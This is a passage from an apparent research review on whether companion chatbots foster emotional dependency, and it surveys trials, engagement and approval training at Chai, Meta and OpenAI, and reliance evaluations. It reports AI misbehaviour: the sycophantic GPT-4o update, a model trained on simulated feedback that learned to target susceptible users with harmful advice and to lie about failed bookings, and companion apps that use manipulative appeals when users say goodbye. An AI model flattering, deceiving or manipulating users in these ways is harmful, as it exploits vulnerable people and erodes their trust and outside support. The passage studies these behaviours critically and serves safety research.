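Volunteers in these trials also had not sought out the chatbot they were given. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 487 participants stated whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a person, and some then got the partner they had not chosen. The AI's support had an advantage only for people who wanted it. If that applies to companion apps, trials that assign everyone a chatbot will understate how much chatbots appeal to people who download one themselves.

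Samples from the general population include few people who are likely to become dependent, so even a large effect on those people would barely change a group's average.

### Trials with distressed and lonely people

Some newer trials have recruited potentially more vulnerable people, but they mainly measured benefits. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which students with psychological distress used an AI platform, attended group therapy in person or joined a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the AI group had lower anxiety scores than the therapy group. Students who felt a stronger working bond with the AI used it more, and this was indirectly associated with greater improvement. The investigators think such systems are best suited to early help or use alongside other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational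 AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

In a therapeutic setting, the user's bond with the AI may be part of what helps, which complicates any plan to reduce attachment. But a student who feels less anxious could still be unable to manage without the AI, and an anxiety score would not measure that.

Benefits for loneliness look smaller. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a wellbeing AI became less lonely over a semester than a control group, but the standardized effect was only 0.03. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* covers a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students messaged a chatbot, messaged a stranger, or wrote a short journal entry. Messaging a stranger reduced loneliness more than messaging the chatbot, even though the chatbot was highly supportive.

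In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 of the 78 participants in the chatbot group as psychologically vulnerable, based on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. They did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other 47, but with so few people only a large difference would have been detectable.

None of these trials targeted people who already used companion apps heavily, so the evidence about such users is still mostly observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less human contact. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the other 743 users did not reply to the second survey.

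Researchers would find it hard to justify giving vulnerable people a chatbot they expect to cause dependency. A more acceptable trial would recruit heavy users who already want to cut down and randomly assign half of them a less relationship-seeking version of their own companion. The researchers would need cooperation from the company that runs the companion and a plan for helping anyone who reacted badly to the change.

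## How training for approval or engagement can encourage dependency

Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot relationship-seeking on purpose, but a company could make a similar one by accident if it trained a model for approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, or for engagement, meaning how long people chat and whether they come back. Neither signal measures whether a user is better off months later. Training could therefore favour replies that people like and return for, even if those replies gradually leave them with less support elsewhere.

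### A simple model

Take again the woman who writes to a chatbot when her sister lets her down. Let x stand for how far its replies take the place of other support. At x = 0 the chatbot comforts her and encourages her to talk to her sister. At x = 1 it comforts her, takes her side and never suggests calling anyone. The company trains the chatbot to maximize:

reward per session = approval + λ × chance that she returns

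The company chooses λ, the weight on return visits. If approval and the chance of return both rise with x, training pushes x towards 1 whatever λ is.

Her welfare depends on x in two ways. A higher x gives her more comfort during the session, but it also weakens her other relationships slightly, which lowers her welfare at every later session. Over n sessions:

welfare = n × (h + g × x) − c × x × n(n − 1)/2

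Here h is the benefit of a session at x = 0, g is the extra comfort at x = 1, and c is the amount by which one session at x = 1 reduces the benefit of each later session. The last term contains n(n − 1)/2 because the first session affects n − 1 later ones, the second affects n − 2, and so on. The total extra comfort grows in proportion to the number of sessions, while the total loss grows roughly with its square. Raising x therefore lowers her total welfare when n is greater than 1 + 2g/c.

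### Twenty sessions with two chatbots

A policy is a chatbot's way of choosing replies. The table compares a side-taking policy (x = 1) with an outward-looking one (x = 0). The numbers are invented, and we assume that the woman completes all twenty sessions with either policy.

| | Side-taking | Outward-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating of a single session, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Chance that she returns the next day | 90% | 80% |
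| Benefit of a session, before lasting costs | 5 | 4 |
| Cost to each later session | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total welfare after 1 session | 5 | 4 |
| Total welfare after 10 sessions | 41 | 40 |
| Total welfare after 20 sessions | 62 | 80 |

The side-taking policy gets more approval and return visits, so training would select it. Welfare is equal under the two policies after 11 sessions, and from then on it is lower under the side-taking policy.

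Collecting ratings later would not correct the preference for side-taking replies. By the twentieth session, a side-taking reply gives the user a net benefit of only 1.2 points, but an outward-looking reply would give her just 0.2, so she would still prefer the side-taking one if she compared them. The outward-looking reply scores so low because the nineteen earlier sessions have weakened her other relationships, and one good suggestion cannot repair them. Rewarding return visits doesn't help either, since a user whose sister has stopped calling has more reason to open the app.

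The result depends on c, which none of the studies below measured. If c were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the side-taking policy would still lead by 90.5 to 80 after twenty sessions and would fall behind only after 41 sessions. If c were zero, training for approval would only make the chatbot more comforting. The gap in ratings may also narrow with time, as it did when the early appeal of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking versions faded.

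### Chai's experiments with longer conversations

The most direct evidence that a company can increase engagement by choosing replies likely to promote it comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained scoring models on user behavior, which avoided the need to pay people to compare replies. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without requesting a new one, and a third combined the two.

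Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot produced four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, but it shifts what users see in much the same direction as training would. The researchers assigned new users to one of the three scoring models or to a chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. These were the changes relative to the chatbot without a scoring model:

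| Replies chosen so that the user would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scoring model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so long conversations and return visits are evidently different things. Users mostly ask for another reply when the first one is bad, so many people may have returned because the chatbot had improved. Conversation length also depends on things that have little to do with a user's bond with a chatbot. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

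Chai's scoring rule shows how training could encourage dependency, although Chai did not measure dependency itself. The rule, which was used to predict whether a user would continue a conversation, treated the last reply before the user left as a failure. A reply that persuaded a woman to stop typing and call her sister would therefore count against the chatbot. Rules like this might also contribute to the manipulative replies that some companion apps give when users say goodbye.

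After a user's death in 2023, a co-founder of Chai told Vice that the company itself had optimized the model to be more emotional, fun and engaging, according to the AI Incident Database. This confirms the company's aim but does not show that the optimization caused the death. According to its published timeline, Chai began training the chatbot's own weights in May 2023 to make sessions less likely to end. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared several of Chai's systems by engagement and 30-day retention among real users. By November 2025, the company's stated goal for its training research was to increase revenue and screen time. The following month, it reported a 25% rise in both after moving to larger models.

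### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta tested training for approval on its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts, then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, trained with no weight, moderate weight or high weight on the predicted hearts.

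The high-weight version received 28% more hearts, a small change in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The gains were greatest in roleplay, relationship support and casual companionship, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Its helpfulness, as scored by another model, fell by 16%. Users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, though this is only a correlation.

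Training on hearts also made the chatbot more likely to end conversations, even though it otherwise looks like a step towards dependency. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the training rewarded the model for saying goodbye. In some cases it repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not finished talking.

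Chai's rule penalized ending a conversation, while Meta's reward unintentionally favoured it. The effect of training on user feedback therefore depends on which action the company counts as approval. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention as a future signal, and rewarding retention might remove the pressure to say goodbye.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

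According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem. It also says ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

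Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to release the update based on the users' response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, users in the trial were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going.

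This episode is close to the model above, in which the side-taking policy gets both more approval and more return visits. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up reward. The company also withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to learn whether it made users dependent.

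Many users complained as soon as the update reached everyone, which suggests that blatant flattery can put people off, though a milder form may last longer. OpenAI went back to its March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The company has since promised to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

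*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce a chatbot that behaves badly only towards susceptible people, which would be harder to notice than one that flatters everyone. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from users played by another language model.

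In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

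Harm to so few people would barely change an average. It also did not show up on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

The researchers tried mixing in safety training, but it had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings lied less with the filter, but talked users out of booking instead.

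These experiments show what training can do when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They studied bad advice and deception, not dependency. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

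Within a year, Meta and OpenAI had both reported training models on feedback from real users. Neither company said in its report whether the model learned to treat susceptible people differently. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation, which would not show whether a chatbot treated a few people differently within each type.

### How users and a preference model judged Claude

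In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Ratings were below average, however, when users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote, or when their value judgements seemed to have been distorted. Some of those who acted had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know that anything was wrong.

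This resembles the delayed harm in the model, but the drop in ratings results partly from the method. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Anthropic also cautions that people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers did not report separate ratings for conversations that showed dependency, so the result is only indirect evidence about dependency.

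Companies can train a chatbot using scores from a preference model instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies did not much change how likely the selected reply was to be disempowering.

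The preference model was therefore more neutral than the users' ratings. That is reassuring about one possible cause, but a neutral preference model will not correct a chatbot that already gives disempowering replies. The test also used artificial prompts, and the model that graded the replies sometimes graded them differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

### Does such training make users dependent?

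Experiments by Chai and Meta showed that selecting or training for user feedback changes how a chatbot behaves and how people respond to it. Neither showed that anyone became dependent. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer, because it linked relationship-seeking behaviour to separation distress, but the researchers produced that behaviour with a steering vector. It is an open question whether training for approval would produce enough of the same behaviour to have the same effect.

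Training for approval could also make a chatbot warmer without making people dependent on it. A user might like a cheerful chatbot, get what she came for and leave sooner, especially if it asks fewer follow-up questions. Even heavy use does not show what a company trained its chatbot for. Company documents reportedly show that users of the companion app Talkie or its Chinese counterpart spend more than 70 minutes a day on them, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), but they may spend that long because they enjoy the stories.

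OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign of usefulness. A user who cannot decide anything without ChatGPT would also return often, so return visits alone can't be used to tell that user from one who finds it useful.

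A company can also select for return visits without using them as a training reward, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that brings the most people back, much as Chai's app selected among four replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet this goal by making ChatGPT more useful, more widely known or harder to give up.

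Companies could test whether training for engagement encourages dependency by adding a questionnaire to experiments they already run. Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 new users in each group. If 1,000 people per group had answered a dependency questionnaire after a few months, the company could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. It would also have had to contact people who had left the app, because surveying only current users would miss those who had managed to quit.

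## Training models to discourage dependency

Developers can also train a chatbot to discourage dependency, for example by rewarding replies that encourage users to keep up their friendships. OpenAI has published the most detailed results. Anthropic has set a standard for healthy reliance and trained Claude to flatter people less when they ask for personal advice. Both companies have good evidence that their models' replies improved, but neither has shown that users became less dependent.

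### OpenAI's procedure

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly to reduce emotional reliance, its name for unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI describes five steps:

1. Staff define the problem by listing the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. They look for those harms in tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Outside experts on mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
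4. Staff train the model further and, where necessary, change the product.
5. They measure again to check that the changes worked, and repeat the process if they did not.

OpenAI writes and refines what it calls a taxonomy, a detailed guide to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and should not reply. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the October update, which also covered psychosis, mania and suicide. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated replies from different models. OpenAI does not say exactly how it used the ideal replies. It could have trained the model to imitate them, or rewarded it for replies that a grader judged similar.

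In one published example of what OpenAI was aiming for, a user says that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user and says that it is there to add to what people give the user, not replace it, and that people can surprise and challenge the user in ways a chatbot cannot. It then asks why talking to it feels easier.

OpenAI scores replies in bulk by using another language model to classify each one as following or breaking the company's policy. The score is the share of replies that follow it.

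### The October 2025 results

OpenAI reported three improvements in how the model handles emotional reliance:

- In real ChatGPT conversations, the rate of replies that fell short of the taxonomy was about 80% lower than with the August version of GPT-5.
- Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations (n = 507) found 42% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, an older model.
- On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the automated grader judged 97% of the new model's replies compliant, compared with 50% for the August version.

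The improvement on the difficult test is the largest, but also the easiest to overestimate. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed on 10% of conversations, but not always the same ones, a test made up of the first model's failures would give that model 0% and the second about 90%. This kind of selection may explain some of the rise from 50% to 97%, but probably not most of it, because replies in real conversations also improved.

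The 80% figure does not have that problem, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind it. A fall from 10% to 2% and one from 1% to 0.2% are both 80% reductions, but the first would affect ten times as many replies.

The clinicians' ratings are the most independent evidence, because the clinicians used their own judgement rather than an automated grader. They also show the smallest improvement, 42%. Some of that may reflect progress made before the October training, because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had found too sycophantic that spring.

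Clinicians also disagreed with each other. Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had flipped a coin. A score of 97% therefore means the model almost always follows OpenAI's taxonomy, not that a given clinician would approve of 97% of its replies.

### Tests with simulated users

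The October test graded only the last reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI has since added a test in which another language model plays a difficult user and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. If the chatbot encourages exclusive attachment in its third reply, the simulated user can build on that in its next message. The grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that comply with policy.

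OpenAI publishes the scores in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These are the emotional reliance scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August:

| Model | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.992 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.995 | 0.987 |
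| GPT-5.5 Instant, first release | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.965 |

Scores are comparable only within a card, because OpenAI keeps changing its tests, graders and models. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored 0.995 in May and 0.987 in August.

When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the score fell from 0.989 to 0.961, meaning the share of replies that broke policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 20 replies would have risen from 20% to 55%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real figures are likely to be lower.

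OpenAI found neither this drop nor the similar one when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant statistically significant, so both may be noise. But two updates brought the score back up after the earlier drop, which is also consistent with each new model needing some of the training again.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about emotional reliance. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later that month, did not differ significantly from the GPT-5.6 versions.

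OpenAI holds its models to a stricter standard with users it believes are under 18. It trains them not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. In a separate test of difficult conversations with teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.937, but the difference was not significant. All three GPT-6 models later scored higher than their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

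Testing a chatbot with simulated users is clearly better than judging single replies, but each test still covers only one conversation. Simulated users also have no real friendships, so the test can detect when a chatbot discourages friendships but not whether anyone's friendships suffer as a result.

### INTIMA and other outside tests

Researchers outside the large AI companies have built tests of their own. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, describe a set of 368 messages that a user might send to a chatbot they are attached to. They began with 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT, identified recurring behaviours, and had three language models write messages that displayed them. The final set covers 31 behaviours in four categories:

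- Assistant traits: the user treats the chatbot as a person, for example by naming it or calling it funny.
- User vulnerabilities: the user mentions loneliness, grief or a hard time, or uses the chatbot as a therapist.
- Relationship and intimacy: the user describes the chatbot as a friend or partner, or prefers it to people.
- Emotional investment: the user talks to it every day or gets lost in conversation.

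A grading model, Qwen-3, then checks each reply for eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expressions of feeling, attempts to keep the conversation going, and language that isolates the user from other people. The other four maintain boundaries: suggesting human contact, saying that the chatbot cannot replace a professional, explaining the limits of software, and declining to act as a person.

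All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Isolating language was the rarest of the reinforcing traits.

The models' weaknesses differed by category, which a single overall score would not show. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to decline to act as a person and to suggest human contact when users described a relationship with the chatbot. But it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users revealed a vulnerability, while OpenAI's o3-mini set them more often.

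It is less clear which replies are better for users. In one example from Kaffee and colleagues, a user says that talking to the chatbot has been a lifeline during anxiety and depression. Phi-4 recommends seeing a mental health professional, whereas Claude says the user's feelings are valid. A good friend might do both, perhaps comforting the user first.

INTIMA's standards also appear to differ from OpenAI's. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, the model says it can be there anytime and ends with a question. Kaffee and colleagues highlight a similar offer from o3-mini as encouraging companionship, and they count follow-up questions as a way to keep users talking. OpenAI's example also recommends human contact, so it would probably be scored under INTIMA as both encouraging and discouraging companionship. Training a model to score well on one of these tests would not necessarily help it on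 the other, and neither test has been checked against what happens to users.

The models in the INTIMA study are now well over a year old, and newer, larger tests cover mental health more broadly. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released up to July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggle with roleplay or creative writing about suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

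These tests make it plausible that models have also improved on INTIMA's messages since 2025, but they do not prove it, because a chatbot can respond well to a suicidal user and still encourage a lonely one to depend on it.

### Anthropic's standard for reliance

Anthropic trains Claude on a long statement of values called a constitution. Anthropic says it prefers broad principles to rigid rules in most areas because a model can apply principles to situations that nobody anticipated. On dependency, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts reliance in forms that the person "would endorse on reflection."

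Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

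This standard would allow the housebound woman's reliance if she still endorsed it after considering what it costs her.

Claude has to guess what a user would endorse, which is difficult. If the student who checks every text message with a chatbot has never said that this bothers her, each request looks like an ordinary one for help with wording. Unless Claude can see her earlier conversations, it cannot tell whether this is her first request of the day or her fortieth. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism and says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, so when in doubt, Claude will probably help her with the text.

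### Training against sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic has published more about sycophancy than about reliance itself. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, each from a different user, the user asked for advice on what to do in their own life. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

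Relationship advice produced the most sycophantic conversations in total, so Anthropic focused on it. Claude often agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped the user see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

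At those overall rates, pushback in 21% of relationship conversations would produce sycophancy in only about 11% of them, but the actual figure is 25%. Most of the excess sycophancy in these conversations must come from something else, such as one-sided stories or a stronger effect of pushback when the subject is a partner.

Anthropic then wrote artificial scenarios in which users pressured Claude in the ways the company had observed, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. This resembles preference training, except that the grades are based on a written standard rather than on what users like.

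Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the opening of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as the new model's own. This makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations and also improved in other areas of advice.

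Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data because many other things changed between the two models. It could have tested the data's effect by training two copies of Opus 4.7, one with the relationship scenarios and one without.

Results also depend on how hard the test is. In an earlier post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations that began from scratch. But when Opus 4.5 continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course in only 10% of them. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%, because Anthropic had trained it to push back more. Some of the older conversations may have needed no correction, so the ideal score is not necessarily 100%.

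Less sycophancy could reduce dependency if people keep returning to a chatbot because it takes their side. But better advice could give them more reason to rely on it. If Claude becomes very good at judging text messages, the student may consult it more often and her friends less. Anthropic did not measure whether this happens. It found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, and it acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom they would have asked without Claude.

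### Other training objectives

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly reward good replies. A developer could instead reward good results for the user, or target the behaviour that creates attachment. Nobody has yet shown that any of the following methods reduces dependency.

Developers could collect ratings after the user knows the consequences of a reply. In the earlier example of a woman whose sister lets her down, the first side-taking reply feels better at the time than an outward-looking one. But including its effect on the next 19 sessions, it is worth only 1.2 points, compared with 4 for the outward-looking reply. If she rated the two replies after the twentieth session, she should prefer the outward-looking one.

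Delayed ratings can correct only the harm that users recognize, and a user may not connect a lapsed friendship with something a chatbot wrote three months earlier. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave Claude more thumbs-up ratings than average.

Another option is to reward the chatbot for how users are doing after many sessions, for example with:

reward = change in wellbeing over three months − β × change in dependency score

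Here β is the weight the developer gives dependency relative to wellbeing. Although the user does not have to identify a cause, training has to assign credit among several hundred replies using one number for three months of conversation. The user's life also changes for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, which makes this harder. Williams and colleagues found that training was unstable with conversations of only ten turns.

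A company could compare finished models by their users' dependency scores over a period of months and release the one whose users were less dependent. This would be much easier than training on every reply. If the company compared return visits over the same period instead, it would favour whichever chatbot was hardest to leave.

The simplest change would be to penalize isolating language. The developer would train a classifier to recognize replies that belittle the user's friends or present the chatbot as better than people, and subtract the classifier's score from the reward. This should remove the most blatant cases, but INTIMA found few of those. A reply that merely agrees that the user's sister was selfish contains no isolating language, yet ninety such replies could still keep the two apart. Williams and colleagues also found that filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to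 subtler manipulation, so a model might learn to add a sentence about the value of friendship and otherwise behave as before.

Developers could also use a steering vector to make a chatbot less relationship-seeking. This approach has the best evidence from real users. People in the British trial felt less separation distress with colder versions and rated them about equally helpful. But the trial measured attachment in new users, so it did not test whether making a familiar companion colder helps someone who already depends on it.

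### Whether users became less dependent

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that such training reduced users' dependency, and no other developer appears to have done so. OpenAI has not shown that its training reduced the share of weekly users with signs of heightened attachment, which was 0.15%. Its 80% improvement is in how the model replies to these users. If ChatGPT suggests calling a friend to a user who talks to it for three hours every night, that reply counts towards the improvement whether or not the user calls anyone.

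OpenAI already runs the kind of experiment that could fill this gap. Before releasing GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, it tested them online with real users and found no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, even though both models had scored lower in tests with simulated users. OpenAI says it will investigate such disparities. But the published result again covers only the models' replies.

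OpenAI could also compare users if it assigned them to the two versions at random. If the safer version reduced the share with signs of heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.12%, the company would need about 235,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the flagged users had been flagged wrongly, the measured drop would be half as large, and the company would need about a million users in each group. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so either experiment would involve a tiny share of them.

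Besides counting flagged users, OpenAI would need to give a dependency questionnaire to a random sample from each group, because training the chatbot changes how people write to it. A user who is told about the value of friendship every time she says she loves ChatGPT may stop saying it but still feel the same.

The experiment would have to last longer than a typical product test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, updated it in May and June, and replaced it with GPT-5.6 in August. To follow people for six months, it would have to keep some of them on an older version. Ideally, the two versions would differ only in their emotional reliance training, since a newer model may also be more useful and give people another reason to come back.

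A null result would also be useful. If users were just as dependent on a model that gave far fewer undesirable replies, the cause might be the chatbot's availability at any hour more than what it writes, and further training to change its replies would be unlikely to help.

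## Removing features that may create attachment

Developers can also remove features that seem to make people attached to a chatbot, and legislators have begun to require this for minors. The evidence is strongest for removing the chatbot's emotional appeals to users who try to leave and its claims to have needs or feelings. The evidence is much weaker for removing memory, which a new law in New York and a proposed one in the European Union would restrict.

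### Appeals when a user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the chatbot a chance to object. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

Researchers audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers classified the companions' replies to this goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, did this.

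If users of the five apps say goodbye as often as the people in the chat records, they would get such an appeal in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

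| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the farewell | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
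| Says it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The widely quoted finding that manipulation increases engagement after a goodbye up to 14 times comes from the most effective reply. The multiple is large because almost nobody kept writing after a neutral goodbye. The reply gained about three messages and 80 seconds. Some of that gain may not require manipulation, since a person told there is one more thing to say will naturally ask what it is. The experiment did not include a harmless reply that also called for an answer.

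Curiosity and anger explained part of why people stayed after a manipulative reply, while enjoyment explained none of it. In 250 conversations where people wrote back after such a reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. The replies therefore delayed people who still wanted to go, which is a reason to remove them even if nobody becomes dependent. But a short delay in one paid session does not show that repeated appeals make it harder to stop using an app.

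Resentment might persuade companies to drop the clingiest replies, but not the most effective one, in which the companion says it has one more thing to tell the user. People who read that reply were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral goodbye. The evidence also covers only what people expected to do after reading about an imaginary app. The researchers did not follow Jessie's users to see whether they came to resent her.

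The most effective reply was one of the less common ones in the audit, which suggests that companies had not simply selected the reply that kept people longest. Some companions may have been imitating clingy characters in fiction, but the researchers could not tell whether the replies came from training, written instructions or neither.

### Companions that resist being left

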